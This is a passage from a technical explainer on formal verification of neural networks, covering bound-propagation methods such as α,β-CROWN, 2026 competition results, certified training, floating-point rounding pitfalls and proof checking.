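Other functions work too, provided that straight lines can bound them from above and below. Li and colleagues list sines, products and the smoother units that some networks use instead of ReLUs. This matters for physical systems, whose equations of motion contain such functions. The bounds are always sound, but one pass is incomplete. In a deep network, the slack from one layer also widens the limits l and u in the next.

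### Branch and bound

When the bounds fail, the verifier can split the problem and try again on each part. The example has four cases, depending on the signs of the two sums:

- if both are positive, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2;
- if only x₁ + x₂ is positive, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2;
- if only x₁ − x₂ is positive, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2;
- if neither is positive, y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, which proves the claim.

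Branch and bound reaches the same result with less work, because it computes bounds after each split and stops splitting a case once its bounds are good enough. Suppose it splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂ first. If this is negative, the second unit contributes nothing, and the upper line for the first gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this case doesn't need a split on the first unit. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits again and gets 2 in both of the remaining cases, finishing with three cases instead of four. The saving can be much larger when a network has hundreds of undecided units, because settling one case early can remove an enormous number of smaller ones.

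A verifier can also split the inputs. The bound x₁ + 2 depends only on x₁, so it makes sense to cut the range of x₁ in half. For x₁ between −1 and 0, new limits on the sums give y ≤ 4/3. For x₁ between 0 and 1, they give y ≤ 8/3, which is slightly too high, and one more cut lowers the bound to 1.8 on one part and 2.4 on the other. Input splitting works well for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. An image with thousands of pixels has too many inputs to split, so verifiers usually split on units instead.

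The two kinds of splitting also differ in completeness. Suppose the claim were y ≤ 2, which is true with no margin. In any box that contains the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1 and has some width in both directions, x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, so the bound stays slightly above 2 and input splitting never finishes. Splitting on units finishes because once every unit's sign is fixed, only a linear program remains. Networks with curved functions in place of ReLUs have no such final stage, so a claim that holds with no margin may never be settled.

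### What α,β-CROWN adds

Current tools combine these methods. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook made over two months with an AI coding agent, uses zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, linear bounds and branch and bound. The leading verifier is α,β-CROWN, which is developed mainly at the University of Illinois and won the 2026 competition. It typically starts by looking for a counterexample, adjusting many trial inputs step by step to bring them closer to violating the claim. If that fails, it tries a single pass of linear bounds, and then branch and bound. Most of its advantage comes from making each bound tighter or faster to compute.

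The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. An undecided ReLU has one best upper line, but any line y = αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below it, and the best α depends on the quantity being bounded. For example, z − max(0, z) is never above 0. With z again between −2 and 2, α = 0 gives an upper bound of z, which can be as large as 2, while α = 1 gives exactly 0. For an upper bound on −max(0, z), however, α = 0 is exact and α = 1 gives 2. In a deep network the choices also affect each other, so α,β-CROWN adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used in training. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and still be sound.

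The β deals with information that a split provides and plain CROWN ignores. Suppose that in one case x₁ + x₂ is known to be negative or zero, and the verifier needs an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂. Over the whole box the bound is 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, but this point doesn't belong to the case. Since x₁ + x₂ isn't positive, subtracting any positive multiple β of it can't make the expression smaller:

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂).

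With β = 1 the right-hand side is x₁, so the bound drops from 3 to 1, which is the true maximum. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to build a constraint into the quantity being optimised. The verifier tunes the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent, so it does not need to solve a separate linear program for every case.

Cutting planes are extra inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some of the impossible points that the triangles allow. In the running example, x₁ is at most 1, so max(0, x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding them gives y ≤ 2 without splitting. The usual upper line gives a looser bound because it uses only the range of the sum x₁ + x₂, not the separate limits on x₁ and x₂. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives a tightest possible description of a single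 unit, but it needs exponentially many such inequalities. Adding only the useful ones during the search solved smaller image-classification problems seven times faster than Gurobi's own cuts. The versions in α,β-CROWN, called GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, can also relate several units to each other.

Graphics processors (GPUs) then provide much of the speed. Bound propagation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, and the cases are independent, so a GPU can process tens of thousands of them at once. Exact methods such as simplex are much harder to run this way.

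Until recently, α,β-CROWN normally kept the limits l and u that it had computed for the hidden units at the start, even though they could often be tightened after a split. Hidden units outnumber outputs by orders of magnitude, so updating all their limits for every case takes too much computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced two ways to update them with less computation, both using linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

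Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box by discarding inputs for which the claim is already proved. In the running example, the first bound, y ≤ x₁ + 2, proves the claim wherever x₁ is at most 0.5, so the verifier keeps only the inputs with x₁ above 0.5. In this smaller box, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and the new bound is y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. Two bound calculations therefore prove the claim without the series of cuts. On one larger network, updating the limits from a smaller box took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds to compute them afresh.

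Complete clipping applies the inequality directly to each chosen hidden unit. For example, if x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, relaxed clipping can only reduce the box to the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 0. In that square x₁ + x₂ can still be 0, whereas complete clipping keeps the limit of −1. With one inequality, the verifier finds the exact best value of one multiplier by sorting a list of candidates. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues found this method over 880 times faster than Gurobi stopped after ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

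The gains from clipping vary by benchmark. On a benchmark about the stability of a drone controller, complete clipping cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5 million, but the time fell only from 115 seconds to 84. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems such as databases, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took almost twice as long because each case needed more work, and relaxed clipping was faster.

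On the ACAS Xu networks, the fastest version proved 139 properties in 150 seconds in total. Reluplex took almost nine days to complete 130 proofs about the same networks. Some of the difference comes from hardware, and the two sets of properties aren't identical, but a factor of about 5,000 is far more than faster computers alone would explain.

Harder problems still take a long time, even with this speedup. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove that a simulated drone is stable over a large range of starting states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days. With complete clipping, it completed the proof in 22 hours, after working through 1.1 billion cases.

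## How large and how accurate are the networks that can be verified today?

Zhou and colleagues let a verifier run for 22 hours on one proof about a drone, but the average time limit in VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, is 141 seconds. Because the time limits are short and many tools try the same questions, the results are a good guide to what verifiers can do routinely. In 2026 the leading tool solved 94% of the questions in the main track. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million, but the largest were often not the hardest to verify.

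### The 2026 competition

Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and related questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report on a regular track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions and an extended track of six less popular benchmarks with 245 questions. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Teams could choose a machine with many processor cores or one with a GPU, and ten chose a GPU.

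Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each question, such as 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu question. The limits for a benchmark should total at most six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this. A question that no tool answered within its limit may therefore still be solvable in a day.

The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 questions therefore counts as much as one with 1,080, and the highest possible total is 2,400.

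| Place | Tool | Score | Questions solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple as a deliberately basic baseline. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, but never splits a problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods mainly help prove true properties.

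α,β-CROWN solved every question on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. These include ACAS Xu, malware classifiers, networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and networks that do jobs inside databases and video streaming services. Of the 209 questions it didn't solve, 190 came from just five benchmarks, all of them about image classifiers. In the extended track it answered all 245 questions, and 154 of the answers were counterexamples. One benchmark there asked 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and the answer was no every time.

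For three of the image benchmarks, the proposers made the problems harder by leaving out images that a single pass of linear bounds could easily prove, but they also shrank some of the networks so that verifiers could handle them. The 94% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the success rate on ordinary questions.

The scores don't measure progress from year to year either, because the benchmarks and tools change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with the same scoring and hardware but only 16 regular benchmarks and seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN won that contest too. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks specifically to track progress.

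### A verifier written by an AI agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook built Vibecheck with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software made mainly by telling an AI what you want. The work took two months, whereas the University of Illinois team began developing α,β-CROWN in 2020, according to the university's article *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*.

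Vibecheck had the best or joint-best score on 15 of the regular benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN did on 21. Their totals differed by 65 points, and a single traffic-sign benchmark had a large effect on that gap. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, and the rescaling made that difference of 14 worth 39 points. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties.

Most of Vibecheck's methods had already been published, including the tuned slopes that α,β-CROWN uses. The only part that Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new" is its branch-and-bound solver. Bak has years of experience with verifiers. He created nnenum, which came 11th this year, and the VNN-COMP website lists him as a general chair of the competition. Several other organisers also entered tools. Vibecheck is therefore good evidence that experts with an AI agent can now build a near-leading verifier very quickly,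 but much weaker evidence that the agent knew something about verification that the experts didn't.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as these results for α,β-CROWN show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
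| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The vision transformers have about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest lattice networks, yet they were much harder to verify. A lattice network has only two inputs, so a verifier can easily divide the input square into small pieces. SobolBox, a tool that only samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs, also got all 32 answers right. Many of the 67 million parameters are zeros because the proposer rearranged the networks into a standard layered form that most tools can read. The image generators also have few inputs, producing whole pictures from just five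 numbers.

For ReLU networks, the difficulty comes mainly from undecided units, whose sum z could be positive or negative across the allowed inputs. If inputs can change by up to ε, a first-layer unit's z can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights on those inputs, so the unit can be undecided only if its original z is within that distance of zero.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, and z is 0.5 for the original image. If every number can change by up to 1/255 (one step on the usual brightness scale), z can move by at most 3,072 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 0.12, so the unit stays active. At 8/255, z can move by 0.96, so the unit is undecided. If only one pixel can change, even from black to white, z can move by at most 0.03, because a pixel has only three numbers. The size of the change and the number of inputs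 that can change therefore both strongly affect whether a unit is undecided, and later layers add to the effect.

A network's number of parameters does not determine its number of units. The first layer of VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, applies the same small filters all over the image, so it has 1,792 parameters but about 3.2 million units. A later layer has 103 million parameters, about three quarters of the network's total, but only 4,096 units.

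This makes the VGG16 result less impressive than the network's 138 million parameters suggest. The 18 specifications start with changes to a single pixel, which can affect at most 576 first-layer units. Others let all 150,528 input numbers change, and α,β-CROWN proved those too, but Ladner and colleagues don't state how large the changes are. A proof for a tiny change to every pixel could be fairly easy. In another benchmark, on recognising objects indoors, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 questions, but the camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

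The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided units. Its authors take an existing network and rewrite it so that it computes exactly the same function with more undecided units. One way to do this uses the fact that

max(0, z) = max(0, 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)).

If z lies between 1 and 3, the unit on the left is always active, but each of the two inner units on the right may be active or inactive. The property to prove and the answer are the same. The two leading tools still solved all 120 questions in this benchmark, but PyRAT solved 78% and Bright, another branch-and-bound verifier, solved 68%.

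Transformers are harder to verify because attention, which combines information from different parts of the input, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. A verifier therefore needs bounds for products and other curved functions as well as for ReLUs. The competition's two transformers have only two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of the 200 questions, even with changes of just 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so it would probably not expose a false proof.

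Models in everyday use can be much bigger. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. That is nearly 200 times as many parameters as VGG16 has, and over 350,000 times as many as the competition's transformers, which are the closer comparison because language models also use attention. But many useful networks are small. Those that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, and seven tools solved all 62 questions about them.

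### Training networks to be easier to verify

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify instead of building a better verifier. This is called certified training. Its basic version, interval bound training, uses the crudest bounds, a separate interval for each number. For each training image, it passes the whole box of permitted changes through the network to get a lower and an upper limit on every label's score. It then compares the lower limit for the correct label with the upper limits for all the others. If the correct label still has the highest score, the network's decision is provably the same throughout the box. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on these worst-case scores, rather than on the actual scores as in ordinary training.

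Two tiny networks show why interval bound training helps. The first computes max(0, x), and the second computes the same function as 10·max(0, x) − 9·max(0, x). For x between 0.9 and 1.1, interval bounds put the first output between 0.9 and 1.1, which is exact. For the second, they subtract a number between 8.1 and 9.9 from a number between 9 and 11, which gives bounds of −0.9 and 2.9. Both networks have the same error on every example, so ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them, but interval bound training favours the first. Over a whole network, it leads to weights that keep the intervals narrow, so fewer units are undecided and a verifier has fewer cases to split.

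The worst-case scores are usually too pessimistic, because the separate limits often can't all be reached at once. Training the network to withstand combinations of scores that no image could produce then reduces its accuracy.

For each image, adversarial training searches for a permitted change that makes the error as large as possible, then trains the network on the changed image. The search may miss the worst change, so it tends to underestimate the worst-case error. Networks trained this way often resist attacks well, but they can be very hard to verify because the training does not keep their intervals narrow.

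MTL-IBP, the method behind the certified networks in the 2026 competition, adds the two errors together:

(1 − w) × (error on the changed image) + w × (error on the interval bounds).

For example, suppose the search finds a change with an error of 0.4, and the interval bounds give an error of 3. The true worst-case error is between the two. With w = 0.1, the training uses 0.66, which may be much closer to the true error than either. A larger w makes the network easier to verify, and a smaller one usually leaves it more accurate. Even a small w can be useful because the final proof is done by a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, whose bounds are far tighter than plain interval bounds.

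### What the guarantees cost in accuracy

Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and used α,β-CROWN to check each on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the results below, standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no change to the image of up to ε alters the answer. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200.

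| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

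Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out without a result. Running those 2,994 one after another would take about 35 days of computing.

Timeouts make some of the comparisons uncertain. At 2/255, certified accuracy is 60% for the wide CIFAR-10 network and 66% for the normal one, but if every check that timed out were eventually proved, the figures would be 74.6% and 72.6%. The wide network might therefore be the more robust of the two, and a faster verifier could show this.

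At 8/255, a faster verifier would help very little. The normal network classifies 57.2% of the images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 35.5% of the images robust and timed out on 1.3%. For the other 20.4% that the network classifies correctly, there must be a permitted change that alters its answer.

Kaulen chose 60 of these questions for the competition, including 18 that had timed out at 1,000 seconds. With an average limit of 360 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck solved 33, and the next best tool solved 20.

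Certified networks also lose a lot of standard accuracy. Ordinary networks have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for years, while the best certified networks are about 10 points behind at 2/255 and about 37 points behind at 8/255. The 8/255 network gets over 40% of unaltered images wrong, which would make it useless for many products regardless of its proven properties.

Some loss of accuracy would be unavoidable if ε were large enough. If every number in an image could change by half the brightness range, any image could become the same uniform grey. A network gives that grey image only one label, so it couldn't be both correct and robust on images from two different classes. With ten equally common classes, certified accuracy couldn't exceed 10%.

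This argument doesn't apply at 8/255. Two images can be turned into the same image only if all 3,072 of their numbers are within 16/255 of each other, and photographs of different things almost never are. People can also still recognise the pictures after such a change. So I think most of the loss at this size comes from current training methods rather than a fundamental limit. Making the network wider barely changed the results at 8/255, which suggests that network size isn't the main problem. But the distance between images shows only that some function is both accurate and robust on these images. A network has to learn such a function from 50,000 training images and then classify new ones correctly, and nobody knows how much accuracy it must lose in doing so.

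## Can a verifier's answer be trusted?

All the figures for certified accuracy depend on the verifier being right, and a verifier is a complicated program that can have bugs. Even a verifier without bugs can prove something about the network's exact mathematics that doesn't hold when the network runs, because computers round most of the numbers they calculate.

### Rounding and the order of operations

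Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) it can store only every second whole number. A computer working out 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gets 0 if it adds first, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, but gets 1 if it subtracts first.

A unit in a network may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. A GPU, for instance, splits a long sum among many processors. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations, notes that some systems force the results to be reproducible, but that doing so makes them significantly slower and takes significant engineering work.

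*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if they always contain whatever the deployed network outputs. Verifiers can achieve theoretical soundness by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed this way need not be practically sound.

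A verifier that adds numbers in a different order from the computer can produce limits that exclude the computer's output. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 + 1. A verifier that adds the two 1s first never has to round, so its lower and upper limits are both 2⁵³ + 2, the true answer. A computer that starts from 2⁵³ rounds away each 1 in turn and outputs 2⁵³, which is outside those limits. If the verifier had used the computer's order, its limits would have been 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 4, which contain both answers. Trying every order is impractical, since there are over 34 million ways to add just ten numbers.

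Szász and colleagues also tested several well-known verifiers on networks deliberately built to behave differently in different computing environments. These networks caused every verifier tested to give wrong answers, so a proof from such a tool is weak protection against a supplier who wants to cheat.

The risk looks much smaller for networks that have not been tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for errors in a formally verified certifier (a program that proves local robustness) that computes with exact fractions. The search found false certificates for all three image networks tested, but only for input changes with a total size between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found none at the sizes normally used, 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the networks to make their rounding errors much larger, which barely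 affected their accuracy. At the normal sizes, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 7.9% of those for small colour photographs. The certifier does not account for rounding, so it cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Continental announced in slides a verifier designed to handle floating-point sums in any order, with a publication to follow. Engineers can also avoid the problem by using fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers is exact unless the total is too big to store, so the order doesn't matter. Multiplication still needs rounding, but its error is easier to limit.

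*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) does this for networks that control cars and aircraft. It first proves that the controlled system stays safe under disturbances up to a stated size, then generates fixed-point code whose rounding errors stay below that size. The guarantee covers both the physics and the code, but only if engineers can deploy the generated code, which rules out networks that have to run in floating point on a GPU.

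Another option is to verify the floating-point program itself with tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error such tools could catch. The function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that the function never decreases would therefore not hold for the actual program.

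Manino and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of them and a wrong answer for 3%, so roughly one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Results improved sharply after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, which suggests that part of the problem was that neural network code had received little attention.

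Murray's own method works on larger networks because it solves a simpler problem. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the correct label leads by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 5 points per unit of distance. A change of size 0.3 can then reduce the lead by at most 1.5, so the label is safe. Rounding breaks this argument because it can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate limit on the rounding error, valid for every input within the permitted distance. If rounding could reduce the lead by another 0.6, the total reduction could reach 2.1, so the method would not certify the label.

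The table gives the share of test images certified for 32-bit networks. The last column uses extra measurements from running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment.

| Images | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
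| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its inputs are much larger relative to the permitted change, and the limit on rounding error grows with the size of the input. The network's size doesn't explain the loss, since a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on another set of handwritten characters. Allowing for rounding error caused no loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no images, which is a serious limitation because many chips now run networks in 16 bits or fewer. The method also covers only plain layered networks so far, not convolutional networks or transformers.

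The tool is fast, though, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. ERAN, which Murray believes is the only other public tool that accounts for rounding error on networks this size, took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU. Even with settings that underestimate the rounding error, ERAN lost 30% to 99% of its verified results on four of the five image sets.

### Wrong answers in competition

For most questions in VNN-COMP, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample and count the proof as wrong if the output breaks the specification. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

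In 2025 the organisers discovered that the same input could break a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another, because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the contest twice, once with an exact check and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. The number of errors rose sharply:

| Tool | Errors, exact check | Errors, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
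| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

NNV and nnenum also swapped fifth and sixth place. Many of the extra errors may not be real mistakes. Suppose an output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.9999995. A proof that the output stays below 1 is correct, but the tolerance makes the input that reaches the maximum count as a counterexample, so the correct proof gets a penalty. SobolBox differs because it only samples inputs and so never proves anything.

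Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software versions. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but other tools' proofs do not count as wrong. The compromise is sensible, although the organisers' output is itself rounded.

Under these rules, α,β-CROWN and CORA made 1 error each, SobolBox 2, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. The other five tools, including Vibecheck, made none. These counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. The counterexample errors are much less dangerous because anyone can test a counterexample. Agate is an early version of a new tool, and a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on one benchmark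 of text classifiers.

Benchmarks with known answers can catch false proofs that no competitor would expose. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles, half with a solution and half without, translated into networks much as in the NP-completeness proof. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors there, out of 79 answers. The α,β-CROWN team designed another benchmark, SoundnessBench, to contain counterexamples that are hard to find. Their tool found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT 7 and CORA none, so if only weaker tools had competed, most false proofs on these questions would have passed as correct. α,β-CROWN made its only error on this benchmark.

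Both benchmarks use simple, common layer types. A tool that does well on them could still have a bug in its code for other layers, such as attention in transformers.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Verifiers provide a counterexample when they find one, but they usually give no evidence when they report a proof. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, point out that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, so bugs are inevitable. If a verifier writes out its reasoning, a much simpler program called a proof checker can confirm it, and users need to trust only the checker.

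*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proof production for neural network verification, using Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases, with a short certificate for each final case.

The earlier example with two ReLU units shows what a certificate looks like. The claim was that y never exceeds 2.5, and when both units are active, y = 2x₁. A counterexample in this case would need x₁ ≤ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ 2.5, or equivalently −2x₁ ≤ −2.5. Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding it to the last gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The certificate is the two multipliers, 2 and 1. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists what the checker has to confirm: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the number left on the right is below zero.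 Finding the multipliers means solving a linear program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If a rounding error has produced a false proof, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

The main drawback is the size of the proof. A counterexample is always short, but some true claims may have no short proof. Showing that they all do would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in computer science. The 22-hour proof about a drone had 1.1 billion cases, so storing a one-kilobyte certificate for each would take about a terabyte. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unneeded steps from proofs. Its best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and 30–88% faster to check, but added 7–20% to the verification time.

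For larger networks, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) proposes proving the claim for a simplified network and separately proving that the simplification is valid. This work is preliminary. Both VNN-COMP reports describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, so the competition's results still depend mostly on trust in the tools.

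The checker has to be reliable too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. Researchers have therefore written another checker in Imandra, a language that let them both run the checker and prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this checker as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Even a perfect checker confirms only what the proof covers, which is normally the network in exact arithmetic.

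### Verifiers that are proved correct

Proving a whole verifier correct would make separate certificates unnecessary, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool, which is a large library that runs on several platforms. Such a proof is realistic for Lipschitz certifiers because they are so simple. Once the Lipschitz constant is known, certifying an image takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a comparison for each competing label.

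The formally verified certifier that Murray attacked is of this kind. It avoids rounding in its own calculations by using exact fractions, but these grow very long. Computing the numbers behind the constant took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network, which has at most twelve hidden layers of 512 units. Murray's version of the same calculation uses 64-bit floating point, tracks the possible error, and takes 19.5 seconds. The two results agree to about ten significant digits.

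Murray gave up some assurance for this speed. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the mathematics, including the treatment of rounding, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray tested its core against the verified certifier, and the two gave identical results on three networks. So far, users can choose between a certifier with verified code that ignores rounding in the network and one with unverified code that allows for it. Murray wrote the Rocq proofs with the help of AI tools and audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorems by hand. If such help keeps making proofs easier to write, verifying the Python code looks manageable.

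## What can be proved about a network that controls a physical system?

A safety proof for a network that controls a machine has to cover both together. Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu did this by working backwards from near collisions, whereas most tools work forwards from the starting states.

Control engineers call the machine the plant and describe its motion with an equation of the form

ẋ = f(x, u).

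Here x is the state (for a car, its position and speed), u is the control, such as a braking command, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The network reads x at fixed intervals, sets u, and holds it constant until the next reading. A verification question also specifies a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and usually a time limit. The system is safe if no run from any starting state enters the unsafe set within the limit. Some specifications also require every run to reach a goal.

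*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 units sets the rear car's acceleration ten times a second. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at the starting speed. A proof has to cover 50 decisions in a row, from infinitely many starting states.

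### Following all the runs at once

The reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given time. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that computing this set exactly is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, so no program can do it in every case. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable one. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, either the system is unsafe or the enclosure is too loose to prove it safe.

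*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes one step of the calculation. The tool first bounds the network's outputs over the current enclosure, for instance with CROWN. It then encloses the plant's motion until the next reading, for every control within those bounds. This enclosure must cover the moments between readings, because a robot that is clear of an obstacle at both readings could still hit it in between. The enclosure at the end of the interval is the starting set for the next step.

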